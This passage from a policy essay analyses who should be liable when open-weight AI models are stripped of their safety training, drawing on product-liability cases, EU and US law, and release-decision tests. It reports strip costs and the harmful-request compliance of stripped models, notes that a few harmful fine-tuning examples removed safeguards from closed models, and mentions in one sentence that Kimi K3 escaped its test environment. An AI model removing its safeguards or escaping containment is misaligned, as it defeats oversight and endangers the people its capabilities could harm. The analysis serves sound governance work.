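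The manufacturer knew its customer was making holes in the gates, because its representatives had seen them on two identical machines. It had written to complain about the practice but refused to change the design. An expert testified that two modifications would have let the employer make its beads safely. The jury put 40% of the fault on the manufacturer, but New York's highest court overturned the verdict. It held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else substantially alters a safe product and the alteration causes the injury, even if the manufacturer could foresee the alteration. The judges wrote that the duty of care does not extend to designing a product "whose safety features may not be circumvented".

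Six years later the same court let a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard go to trial in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986). There was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard, so a jury could find it unsafe as sold.

*Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), again from the New York Court of Appeals, dealt with warnings. Luis Liriano, also 17, injured his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard at his employer's shop. The machine carried no warning to use it only with the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the consequences of an alteration even when the alteration rules out any claim that the design was defective. The Second Circuit then upheld the verdict in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999). Calabresi, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a warning can tell people that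 a safer way of doing the job exists, as well as point out an obvious danger.

A manufacturer can still be liable for a badly designed guard after someone removes it, as Judge Abdus-Salaam explained in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A farmer had taken a broken plastic shield off a post-hole digger and not replaced it, although a new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. A 16-year-old later lost her arm in the machine. The court let her $8.8 million verdict stand because the jury could find that the shield wore out too soon. One judge dissented, calling the division of fault "soak-the-rich fact-finding" and arguing that nobody would hesitate to blame the farmer if he were as rich as the companies.

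| Case | What happened to the guard | Outcome for the companies that made or sold the machine | Their share of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robinson* | Employer cut a hole in it | Not liable | 40% from the jury, overturned |
| *Lopez* | Someone detached it | Had to face trial | Not decided |
| *Liriano* | Someone removed it at the employer's shop | Liable for failing to warn | 5%, against the employer's 95% |
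| *Hoover* | Owner removed it after it broke | Liable for defective design | 67% in total |

In *Liriano*, a second jury also found the injured worker responsible for a third of the fault. The shares of fault in these cases did not depend on what each party spent. A manufacturer spends far more on a machine than anyone spends on cutting a hole in a window, yet the manufacturer in *Robinson* owed nothing. If a model cost a million times as much to build as to strip, that ratio would be evidence about what the developer could expect, but it would not make the developer 99.9999% responsible.

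*Robinson* is the best precedent for a developer whose model refused harmful requests when it was released. A victim would cite *Lopez* and argue that the developer published the weights so that people could alter them. The developer could answer that it meant people to add languages or medical knowledge, not to remove refusals. That answer is weaker if the developer also published the base model, which never had safety training and so resembles a forklift sold for use without its guard.

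*Hoover* would help a victim who can describe a better safeguard. The victim's expert in that case suggested a steel shield, or a guard whose removal would stop the machine from working. The second suggestion is very close to what Henderson and colleagues wanted for AI models. Engineers know how to build such a guard for a digger, but nobody has built one for a large language model. A victim would have a stronger argument for filtering.

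The duty to warn matters mostly for honest users, because a warning will not stop an attacker. A developer can tell honest users, at almost no cost, that ordinary fine-tuning may weaken the safeguards.

Unlike these employers and owners, a person who uses a stripped model for an attack wants to hurt people. That makes an intervening cause easier to argue than it was in the machine cases. But a stripped model can spread to thousands of users, while a hole in a gate endangers only the people near one machine. Courts outside New York may also give more weight to foreseeability. In *Fahey v. Rockwell Graphic Systems*, a Massachusetts court treated it as the central question even when someone had bypassed a safety device.

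### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive applies to products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 directive it replaces will probably still govern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

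The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. They exclude information and the mere contents of digital files, so a developer might argue that bare weights are only a list of numbers and are therefore excluded. That argument looks weak for a file published for others to run, but courts will have to decide.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. That should protect a university or hobbyist who posts a model for free. A company may not qualify, because giving a product away can still be a commercial activity. Z.ai, for example, publishes a model's weights for free but sells access to the same model. A hobbyist who posts a stripped copy would generally be exempt too, so a victim could not use these rules against them.

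Under the Directive, somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Stripping seems substantial, but where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. Read literally, this definition would make it harder for a developer that listed stripping among its risks to pass responsibility to the person who did it than for a developer that never considered stripping. Courts may well resist that result, since the Directive's preamble defines substantial changes more broadly.

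Open licenses can also complicate a developer's defense. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from a substantial modification that it authorized or consented to. Open licenses typically let anyone modify the model, as the AI Act's open-source exemptions require. A developer would have to argue that general permission to modify a model does not amount to consent to stripping its safeguards.

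The victim must also show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble links to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Using a stripped model for a cyberattack is predictable but not lawful, which is probably the developer's best defense. But a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security flaw. Much would depend on whether a court sees an easily removed safeguard as such a flaw.

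Developers could not rely much on a defense based on the limits of current science. That defense applies only if no one could have discovered the defect, even if no one knew how to fix it, and researchers have been publishing on stripping since 2023.

Even a successful claim under the Directive would leave much of the likely damage uncompensated. Only natural persons can recover, and it excludes purely financial losses and property used only for work. If an attacker used a stripped model to shut down a factory's computers, the factory's owner would get nothing. If the attack also disabled a hospital, a patient injured as a result might have a claim.

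### A federal bill in the United States

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue AI developers and the people who deploy their systems. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists it as still in committee. The bill would cover financial harm, which Europe's rules leave out. According to the National Law Review, it would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterward.

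A developer would be liable for a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. It would be strictly liable, no matter how careful it had been, for a product that was unreasonably dangerous under foreseeable misuse. It would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification".

A modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Every developer of a strong open model now has reason to anticipate that someone will strip its safeguards, so the exception for substantial modifications may not protect developers when they would need it most. The person who strips the model might also avoid liability as a modifier, unless they intentionally misused the model and so caused the harm.

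The bill would let a victim sue a deployer to the same extent as the developer if a court cannot reach the developer or the developer is insolvent. An American company that ran a stripped Chinese model might then be liable for the Chinese developer's conduct as well as its own. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. Neither provision would help a victim if the only deployer is an unidentified attacker.

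### Should the developer pay?

The developer put nearly all of the dangerous ability into the model, chose to publish it and could expect people to strip its safeguards. The developer is also the last party that can act before copies spread too widely to be recalled. If it pays nothing and nobody can find the attacker, the victims bear the whole loss. Liability would make the developer count that loss as a cost of releasing the model.

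An open-weight developer has to do its safety work before release. After OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended a ChatGPT user over concerning behavior, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discussed a proposed duty on AI companies to protect or warn people. An open-weight developer could not fulfill this duty because it cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded.

Developer liability works well when the attacker is anonymous or penniless, provided the developer has money and is within a court's reach. Proving cause is much harder. The victim has to show that the attacker used this particular model, when the evidence may be on a machine that nobody has found, and that the harm more likely than not would not have happened without it.

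Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how demanding that can be. A pooled analysis suggested that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. At that rate, ten of every 14 successes with AI would have happened anyway, and four, or 29%, would have depended on it. A victim with no other evidence would lose, because that share passes 50% only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, which gives 76% by the same calculation. But neither study tested a stripped model, so a court could not apply either figure directly.

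Courts can make it easier for victims to prove causation. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, if conduct is careless because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury follows, the defendant must produce evidence that the conduct did not cause it. Under the new EU rules, a court can presume a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is likely. The developer may rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that an equally capable stripped model was already available.

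The greatest difficulty with strict liability is small developers. A startup that owes $1 billion cannot pay it, and a developer that gives its model away has no customers to cover the cost of insurance. Strict liability might mean that only rich companies and those beyond the reach of the courts are willing to publish strong models. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for strict liability, as for unusually dangerous activities, but concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this category for physical harm.

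Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways counterproductive, because developers who fear lawsuits have less reason to investigate and disclose what their models can do. Ramakrishnan wants outside experts or government bodies to check developers' work before harm occurs. Definitions that depend on what a developer foresaw, like those in the Directive and the Senate bill, could further discourage developers from investigating risks.

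### Or the people who strip and deploy the model?

The argument for holding modifiers responsible is that they deliberately remove a model's safeguards, while developers release models for many purposes, most of them harmless. Someone who then uses the stripped model for fraud or an attack has chosen to do harm. Making the developer pay for that harm can seem unfair, particularly if the developer took every precaution that worked.

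This argument is strongest against a business that sells access to a stripped model. Such a business has a name, customers and probably some assets, and its records may show what output the attacker received, which would help with proof. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also suggests product liability for those who deploy modified models, but acknowledges that liability gives incentives to commercial actors and doesn't address non-commercial misuse. A volunteer who posts a stripped copy under a pseudonym faces little risk from liability.

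A broad rule would also apply to small companies that weaken safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues warn that these companies may know too little about the original model to notice. A fairer rule would hold people liable only if they stripped a model on purpose or ignored a clear warning to test it after fine-tuning.

### What could a platform owe?

A platform that hosts stripped models is easier to find than the people who upload them, and it can remove a file at very little cost. If a staff member could review each of the 6,500 models labeled as stripped on Hugging Face for $100, reviewing them all would cost $650,000. Under the Hand test, a potential loss of $1 billion would justify that spending if the review cut the probability of the loss by more than 0.065 percentage points. The reduction might be smaller than that, because takedowns mainly stop casual users.

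Section 230, a US statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that it does not protect software as such, so whether a model is a post or a product is open to argument. In Europe, the Directive applies to an online marketplace only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by promptly naming a responsible company in the EU. Free downloads from a pseudonymous account will seldom meet those conditions.

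Lawmakers could borrow the second condition and make a platform liable for a stripped model only if it cannot identify the uploader. Platforms would then have a reason to verify uploaders' identities, and victims would have someone to sue, though the defendant might be unable to pay. Security researchers could still share their work under their own names. The cost of checking identities would burden small platforms most, and some uploaders would move to file-sharing networks that don't check them.

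### Should open developers get special protection?

Developers who publish weights give away something valuable, and others decide how to use it. If the law holds developers liable for the worst uses, they may stop publishing, and people who cannot afford to train a model will lose the most. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips that AI needs, and argues that restricting open models may push their users toward channels with less oversight.

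Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, objects that special treatment for open developers revives charitable immunity, the doctrine that charities did not have to pay for harm they caused. Courts came to reject it because a generous purpose does not excuse carelessness. Choi's objection is persuasive against a complete exemption. An ordinary negligence rule can still take the benefits of openness into account, because a court can count losing them as part of the burden of a precaution.

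Lawmakers could address some of the concerns on both sides by giving developers limited protection from liability. A developer would qualify if it tested a stripped version of its own model before release, took affordable precautions that survive stripping, and warned users about accidental damage. A small developer would then know what it had to do, and would have a reason to look for risks instead of avoiding the subject. The tests would have to be cheap enough for a university laboratory, so lawmakers might require them only for models above a certain level of ability.

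Victims of an attack would still go uncompensated if the developer had met those conditions and nobody could find the attacker. When no liable person can pay, the Directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money. If open-weight developers paid into such a scheme according to what their models can do once stripped, a victim would not have to prove which model the attacker had used.

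## What should the ratio count for in a decision to release weights?

The ratio is in the thousands or higher for every large open-weight model with a known strip cost, so a developer deciding whether to release weights should assume that somebody will strip the safeguards. The ratio is little help in estimating how much harm would follow. A developer can try to assess that with three tests, which can give different answers for the same model: judge the model as if it had no safeguards, compare it with what is already freely available, or require the safeguards to survive an attack of a stated size.

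### Treat the safeguards as absent

Under the simplest test, the developer strips the safeguards from its own model, measures what the result can do, and publishes the weights only if it would be willing to publish the stripped copy. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar test, in which developers of open models assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights. The host of a closed model can assess the model as it runs, with filters and monitoring in place.

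Estimates of the ratio for GLM-5.3 run from 2,900 to 25,000, and no figure in that range would change the decision about whether to release the weights. The ratio would matter only if stripping the safeguards became so expensive that almost nobody would pay for it, and no published defense has made it that expensive for a large model.

Because stripping safeguards is cheap, a developer can also afford to test whether it can be done. Anthropic's first attempt to strip GLM-5.3's safeguards cost $4,400, or between 0.015% and 0.034% of the estimated $13 million to $30 million that Z.ai spent on pretraining. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests that testing whether an attacker could add new skills costs far more.

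Whether a model is too capable to release depends partly on how well society can cope. Tse and colleagues give the example of mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a model's advice on viruses less dangerous. But a developer cannot publish weights only in well-prepared countries, so it probably has to consider the least prepared ones.

The test is too harsh on safeguards that an expert can strip. They still stop some careless or unskilled users, and a developer that gets no credit for them may stop funding them. The test also ignores what attackers can already get elsewhere.

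### Compare the model with what is already free

A marginal-risk test accounts for models that are already available, which the ratio of build cost to strip cost does not. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the replacement cost is close to zero and a new release adds little risk. The ratio could still be in the thousands, which would be misleading because the release would remove hardly any barrier to misuse.

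Tse and colleagues would decide how thoroughly to test a model by comparing its capabilities with those of the best closed models. A more capable model would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, an equally capable one would get standardized tests, and a much less capable one would get a simplified evaluation. They note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

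The choice of baseline can decide the result. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 for first place among open models on a general index of ability. By that index, publishing GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3 added nothing. But on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Z.ai's models went from 24.4 to 54.4 in one generation, according to the company's own figures, reproduced in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Government testers had found that neither Kimi K3 nor the older GLM model could produce a full exploit. A developer therefore has to make the comparison separately for each kind of harm.

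Closed models are also an awkward baseline. In Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8) but worse at exploiting them. An attacker can use Fable 5 only through a company that filters requests and can close the account, so the fair comparison is with what the attacker can get Fable 5 to do under those restrictions.

Small additions also accumulate. If each release is 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is 2.6 times as dangerous as the model before the first. Tse and colleagues suggest reviewing the cumulative trend periodically. Reviewers could compare each new model with the best open model from a fixed date, say two years earlier, as well as with the latest one.

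### Require the safeguards to survive a stated attack

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers should open advanced models only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. A developer could turn this into a numerical test by setting a budget of compute, data and expertise, and releasing the weights if the safeguards held against an attacker with that budget. Unlike a test that ignores safeguards, this would reward developers for building better safeguards.

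The choice of attack budget can decide the result, however. If Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team is right, GLM-5.3's safeguards would have survived an attack limited to $1,000 and failed against one of $1,200. The lower budget may be realistic for a typical user, but typical users can download a copy that someone else has stripped. The budget should therefore match what the best-funded person likely to strip the model and post the result could spend.

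A passing test result is also hard to trust. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in many ways, that a safeguard may resist some attacks and fail against others, and that nobody knows which attacks a tester can safely leave out. A published model also has to withstand attacks invented after its release, when the developer can no longer change it.

Today, no published safeguard for a large model would withstand a well-funded attempt to remove it. This test would therefore allow a dangerous model's release only if the stripped version were acceptable, so it gives the same result as a test that ignores safeguards. The two tests will give different results only if defenses improve a great deal.

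### The case for publishing

People who favor open weights generally accept that others will strip the safeguards, and argue that the benefits justify release. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model near the leading edge. Outside auditors can check a developer's claims against what its model does and test attacks with the tools a real attacker would use.

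Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it and use it without a company's permission. GLM-5.3 shows how much they might gain. Before its weights were public, Z.ai tested it with two universities and several security firms and found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). More than 1,000 were of medium or high risk. But they found these flaws while the weights were still private, so the result supports giving defenders early access more than publishing the weights. The best argument for publishing is that it also helps defenders who will never be selected as partners, such as a small hospital's technicians.

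Supporters also want to keep a few companies and countries from controlling AI. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, and renting one means sending their data abroad and depending on a foreign company's terms. An article in Just Security argues against a proposal to restrict American developers' open releases, on the grounds that coercive measures may delay competitors but don't produce scientific breakthroughs.

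These benefits are real, though hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from work on open-source software and open science. The evidence on harm is no better. As of July 2025, they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they warned against treating that as proof of safety.

### Does restricting weights miss the target?

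Gomes argues that withholding weights does not prevent the removal of safeguards, because customers can strip them from closed models too if the provider allows fine-tuning. In one experiment, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples stripped safeguards from a closed OpenAI model as well as from Llama 2. On this view, the danger comes from fine-tuning, and a rule about publishing weights covers only one way to do it.

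The experiment shows that providers need to control fine-tuning. A provider can inspect the training examples, refuse the job, or close the account later, and it can decline to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models. These checks will sometimes fail, since Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised training data as an unsolved problem. Even then, the customer cannot post the altered model for others to download.

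Gomes also expects restrictions to push people toward unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers that Western regulators cannot reach. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips. In both cases people got around rules to obtain things already on sale, whereas an outsider would have to steal weights that a developer has never published. Gomes's argument is stronger when a comparable foreign model is free, because a restriction at home then mostly changes whose model people download.

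As an alternative, Gomes proposes building controls into chips, such as limits on how much computing an unapproved job can use. An experienced team could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards in about three days with eight chips. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop a lot of ordinary fine-tuning, and chips already in use would not have the controls.

### How long does withholding help?

A developer can never recall published weights, so it has reason to wait when it is unsure, provided the delay is long enough to be useful.

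Suppose an equivalent model costs *C* to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. An actor with a budget of *B* can afford it when

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r*

If the model costs $100 million to replace and the cost falls threefold a year, an actor with $1 million has to wait ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years, to afford a replacement. The table shows the wait for other budgets and for rates that cover the range of estimates of how fast training gets cheaper.

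| Actor's budget | Cost falls twofold a year | Threefold | Tenfold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| $10,000 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

If the model cost $1 billion to replace instead of $100 million, every wait in the threefold column would grow by only 2.1 years, and every wait in the tenfold column by one year. Most estimates of *r* count only better methods and data. If chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, a threefold annual fall becomes about 4.5-fold, and the 4.2-year wait shrinks to 3.1 years.

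All of these figures assume that the attacker has to train the model, but somebody else will probably publish an equivalent first. AISI estimates a four- to seven-month lag in cyber ability, so if one leading company withheld its weights while others kept publishing, an attacker would wait only months for a free substitute. A four-year delay would require every capable developer, in China as well as in the United States, to withhold its weights.

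A delay of a few months could give defenders with early access time to find and fix many of the software flaws that a stripped model would exploit. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it. The two weeks between GLM-5.3's launch and the release of its weights would have been too short to fix most of the 2,436 flaws, unless the finders had reported them well before the launch. Preparing for biological misuse, for example by getting every DNA supplier to check its orders, would probably take years, and one company cannot delay the risk that long by withholding its weights. Researchers, hospitals and small businesses would also have to do without the model during any delay.

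### What developers do now

Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from stripped copies | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted users or through a hosted service |
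| Red | The model crosses a defined line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

The test for green ignores safeguards. Yellow is harder to apply because most of the measures that make a yellow model's risk tolerable stop working once its weights are public. A yellow model should therefore stay partly closed until a change such as new test results or better defenses in society moves it into green. If a developer discovers after releasing the weights that its model belongs in red, only measures outside the model can help.

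Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as their example of staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. Cornelißen writes that the company held the weights back on August 14 because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and released them on August 28. Z.ai acknowledged in its documentation that cyber abilities had developed faster than expected. The license permits fine-tuning and commercial use. IT之家 reports that it requires a security review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement does not cover an anonymous person who strips the model's safeguards.

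The framework came out after this release, so Z.ai may not have applied the zones. The green condition would have required it to accept the risk from a stripped copy that can build complete cyberattacks. Z.ai could have argued that defenders would gain more than attackers, but staging the release over two weeks did not make the published model hard to strip. Staging helps if the developer is willing to stop before the last step.

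A developer could also release only part of a model. Casper and colleagues discuss letting users run that part while the developer keeps the rest on a server. This preserves some control, but it slows the model down because every answer requires communication with the server. Nobody yet knows how much it would cost an attacker to reconstruct the missing part.

Few developers publish the tests that these decisions would need. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organization. In that documentation, only OpenAI reported what happened when testers fine-tuned its model, gpt-oss, for harmful uses. No developer mentioned staged release or training the model to resist alteration. Some may have done such work without reporting it.

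Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a larger survey of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all the models had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 75% had some safety information. Often this was only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. More popular models were no better documented. Özcan and colleagues add that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

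### How the United States tests open models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government test certain advanced models up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. On August 4, the White House briefed large AI companies on the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the tests were meant for closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, although an open model might face review later if its abilities jumped. The plan did not cover Chinese models because it relies on developers' cooperation, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

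The White House soon appeared to reconsider. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the leading closed ones. The administration finalized the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes open models. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview given to the big companies.

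Exempting open models from pre-release testing is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model if testers miss a problem but can't recall weights it has released. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should cover open models, and mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment. The best reason for an exemption is the burden on small developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A startup or university would find a licensing system harder to deal with than Google would. Limiting the review to open models with leading abilities, as officials reportedly planned, would spare most small developers.

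Any such review should also include a stripped version of the model, because testers who examine only the intact version might mostly measure how well it refuses.

### What should a developer disclose?

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would state which earlier models a new one derives from, how its developer trained it to be safe, and how it behaves under realistic misuse. For a decision about weights, the card would also need to cover stripping:

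| Item | What to state | What is known for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strip cost | Compute, data and working hours separately, for a first attempt and for a repeat | 2,200 GPU-hours at first and an estimated 600 on a repeat, without wages |
| Success standard | Share of harmful requests the stripped model answers, and the loss of ability allowed | At least 88% of clearly harmful requests, with no measured loss on science questions |
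| Budget tested | The largest attack tried, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards held | They failed within 2,200 GPU-hours |
| Capability after stripping | Results for each kind of harm, next to named open and closed models, with dates | Can build complete cyberattacks |

The figures for GLM-5.3 come from a competitor that examined the model after its release. A developer would need such figures before release, and would need to repeat the tests if it changed the training or gave the model new tools.

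Publishing all this could help attackers. The card would not explain how to strip the model, but attackers could use it to find which capable model is cheapest to strip, and hesitant ones could see that their money would not be wasted. That risk seems modest for a model whose stripped copies appear online within days anyway. It is greater for a safeguard that has held up so far, because the details might reveal which attacks came closest to working. For such a safeguard, the developer could publish rough figures and give the rest to government testers.

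Developers could also game the disclosure by hiring inexperienced testers, stopping after five attempts instead of forty, or training the model to resist the particular attacks in a well-known test. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests already encourages superficial safeguards. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported information tends to favor the company, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms. An auditor should choose attacks that the developer has not seen. The audit should finish before the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward, even though anyone with enough money and skill could then expose a false figure.
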